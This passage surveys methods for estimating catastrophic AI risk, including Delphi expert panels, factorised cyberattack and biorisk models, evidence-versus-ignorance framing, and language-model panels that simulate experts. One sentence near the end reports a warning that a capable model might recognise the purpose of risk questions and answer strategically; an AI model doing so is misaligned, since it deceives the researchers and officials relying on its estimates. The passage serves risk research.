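Panels may also struggle to find the right members. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that useful estimates require people who know both a particular danger and how AI is developing, and that such people are very rare. Jackson and colleagues also point out that nobody can show that a model of AI catastrophes is accurate until some have occurred, even though the model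 is supposed to help prevent them. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a flood model with flood records.

Organisers can still find calibration questions on related subjects, such as the trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with AI help. But someone who predicts the results of such a trial well could be bad at estimating the chance of an epidemic.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and the concentration of power. They recruited participants through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

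The 272 experts came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. Of the 227 whose employer type is listed, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies. Few panel members therefore had direct knowledge of unreleased systems.

For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations took no extra precautions, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that experts rated most severe.

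| Risk | Experts who rated it | No extra precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without extra precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with precautions, all 24 stayed above 5%.

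These figures are hard to interpret because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars in total. An expert thinking about money could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking about deaths, even if they agreed about what would happen. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will cause more than a million deaths.

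The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows, so the percentages should not be added. They also advise against treating 10% as an objective threshold, since small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

### What the Delphi rounds leave unknown

The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments from colleagues, and an AI-written summary of those comments.

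Saeri and colleagues report the results in aggregate and do not show how far the estimates moved between rounds. Small movements would be ambiguous anyway, because the researchers pre-filled each expert's previous answers to save time. An expert who was convinced that nothing should change would look the same as one who clicked through quickly.

The aggregate results also don't show whether technical and policy experts disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, computer scientists and policy specialists made similar predictions, but the questions were mainly about AI progress. The two groups could agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about how well institutions will cope. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers may be able to compare at least some of the groups.

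### Letting experts choose their questions

Participants rated the severity only of risks on which they said they had expertise, so a specialist in privacy law would not have to guess about biological weapons. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions people can't explain. The restriction was loose, however, because the average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks.

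People who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than their colleagues are. Suppose that 30 of 100 AI experts specialise in biological weapons and give a catastrophe a 20% chance on average, while the other 70 give it 5%. The average of all 100 is 9.5%. The specialists may know something the others don't, or they may have entered the field because they were already alarmed. A survey of specialists alone can't show which explanation is right.

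It also means a different panel rated each of the 24 risks. If environmental harm scores higher than fraud, the difference could come from the risks or from the people who rated them. The researchers could separate the two by asking a random sample of participants to rate some risks outside their fields.

Everyone on the panel could choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the concentration of power came second. The specialists also rated both among the most severe risks. But excessive reliance on AI came eighth among the whole panel's concerns and only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings. The comparison is loose because a person can be very concerned about a common harm that is unlikely to become catastrophic.

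### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

Another approach is to ask several narrower questions and combine the answers. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1970s. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided a severe accident into smaller events, such as the failure of a component, and estimated the probability of each.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the idea to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each of their models has four main factors:

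expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding.

Suppose that 50 criminal gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the expected damage roughly doubles to $104 million, although no single change is large. Errors multiply in the same way, so a panel that overestimates all four factors by 20% will report about twice the true damage.

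Human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one of the nine models. That model covered ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. In each round, every expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses along with ranges and reasons.

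The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Part of this difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but a lone expert with good evidence could reasonably give a narrow range far from everyone else's.

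Two answers looked odd. One expert gave a figure only a third as high as the one supplied for a world without AI, apparently without taking the supplied figure into account. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of capability. The first answer looks more like a mistake, but the second could be a considered view that AI makes little difference to that factor. Neither would have been visible in a single overall estimate of damage.

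In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine scenarios can't cover everything that criminals might do with AI, so the total estimate is likely to be too low even if every model is accurate.

### Giving each part to the right member

Murray and colleagues asked the same nine experts about every part of the attack. This had one advantage. When combining the answers, they drew all the factors from one expert at a time, which kept together the answers of someone who was optimistic or pessimistic throughout. But cybersecurity experts may know little about how many criminals would take up a new tool. A mixed-expertise panel could divide the work:

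| Part of the question | Members to ask | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Can the AI system find a certain kind of software flaw? | Engineers who test AI | A test of the system |
| Could a gang use the flaw to get into a small company's network? | Security specialists | A simulated attack |
| How many gangs would try? | Criminologists, police analysts | Records of attacks |
| How much would a victim lose? | Economists, insurers | Insurance claims |

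Some of these parts can be checked now, even if the total can't. The members would have to agree on how capable the AI system is before they started, or some might imagine a much more powerful system than others do. Too many parts would also cause trouble. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five factors has ten pairs that might influence each other, and one with ten factors has 45.

A panel could split a question about pandemics in the same way. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist's yearly estimate for a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. If 0.3% is the risk without those abilities, and the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that models have them, the overall risk is

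0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.42%

If engineers then test a model and find that it has the abilities, the 10% becomes 100% and the overall risk rises to 1.5%. The estimate more than triples even though no biologist has changed their mind about epidemics.

The respondents expected some of the abilities years later than models appear to have gained them. A biologist who gives only an overall estimate has to include a guess about AI, and nobody can remove that guess afterwards if it is badly wrong. If the biologist answers separately about AI's abilities and about the danger, the panel can replace the guess with a test result and keep the judgment about the danger.

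The calculation depends on whether the specialists' 0.3% baseline was the risk without the abilities or already included a 10% chance of them. If it included that chance, the risk without the abilities would be about 0.17%. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covered the risk in 2028, and respondents mostly expected the abilities later, so the first reading is more likely to be nearly right. On either reading, the risk with the abilities is 1.5%.

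That 1.5% estimate is not very firm. The specialists were imagining a future in which models had passed several tests, and they may have pictured more useful systems than the ones that actually passed. The institute's later survey about the laboratory trial, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, also suggests caution. Its respondents thought the chance of a large outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. A good result on written tests had raised the earlier group's estimate fivefold. The groups and questions differed, but it is strange for direct evidence of practical help to have the smaller effect.

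Respondents' forecasts of the outbreak risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so the change could reflect the evidence, deference or a wish not to stand out.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, then counting whatever neither answer accounts for as ignorance.

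Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three are unknown. One side in six definitely has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume the unknown sides resemble those you have seen, the probability is 1/3. In general,

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

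Lohn applies this to the sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study of AI risk. Despite their very different probabilities, the two groups could in principle have had the same evidence for a catastrophe:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

In that case, they would disagree only about how much evidence there is that AI is safe. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, though, and Lohn acknowledges that their arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

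Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If they treat it as evidence of safety, one standard formula gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. The plain average is 17.5%. The formulas assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is unlikely if they have read the same research. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

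Nobody has tested whether belief and plausibility lead to more accurate judgments about AI. Lohn thinks they could be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He recommends them mainly as a way to understand and communicate uncertainty. Asking the two extra questions takes little effort and would help a panel discover why its members disagree. But belief and plausibility are a poor replacement for probabilities, because a minister can weigh a probability against the cost of a precaution, and organisers can score probabilities on other questions.

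Ranges have a much better record, but the studies of Cooke's classical model tested ranges for quantities, such as the number of contaminated meat samples. A panel that puts the chance of an epidemic next year between 0.1% and 2% is giving a range for a probability, and seeing whether an epidemic occurs would not show whether that range was right.

Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate of total expected damage. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates and still rank the same precaution first. That agreement is useful to an official deciding where to spend a fixed budget, but it can also result from a mistaken assumption in both models.

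### Generalist forecasters

Superforecasters could partly make up for the shortage of people who know both AI and a particular danger. They predicted the laboratory trial's results more accurately than virologists did, but they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe left open whether generalists could judge technical details, such as how much a language model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

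Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to distinguish between 24 technical risks. They accept that this choice may have made the probabilities less calibrated. A panel could use both groups by splitting its question. Generalists would estimate how often comparable disasters have occurred, and engineers and biologists would estimate what a new ability would change. So far, generalists have forecast well on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody yet knows how well they estimate rare catastrophes.

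### Panels simulated by language models

Researchers have also begun to replace the human panel with AI. In *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), each simulated panel consists of five copies of a language model, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The copies follow the Delphi method, and another copy writes the summaries between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity test and asked the panel to predict it from other systems' scores. Panels built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points across three tests. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave contained the true score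 only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

Predicting a test score is a capability question. For risk questions, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the simulated panels' estimates with those of human panels. In an earlier study, two groups of human experts had estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware with AI help. The two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by only 5 points. However, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 mm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm.

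For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts were typically within 6% of the human experts on probabilities, but gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. When they combined the factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. This is a serious problem for their other eight models, in which simulated experts estimated AI's effects and one human expert checked for implausible values. Fritz co-wrote both papers, so independent tests would be valuable.

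A simulated panel also has less variety than its roles suggest. When Lorenz and Fritz gave different roles to the same model, the estimates differed on average by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the exchange of reasons. When they gave the same role to two different models, the estimates differed by 4.8 points, and this gap barely narrowed. Five roles played by one model are therefore much closer to one opinion than to five, and an organiser who wants a second opinion is better off using a second model.

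Jackson and colleagues warn of another circularity when AI systems estimate the dangers of AI. A model's training could bias its view of those dangers, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Agreement between several models wouldn't rule out either problem if the models had learned from similar data.

Simulated panels are currently more useful for testing a questionnaire than for answering it. In the ransomware study, the instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question concerned only victims who paid. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran the panel again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median. An organiser could run such a check before asking nine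 specialists for 50 estimates each.
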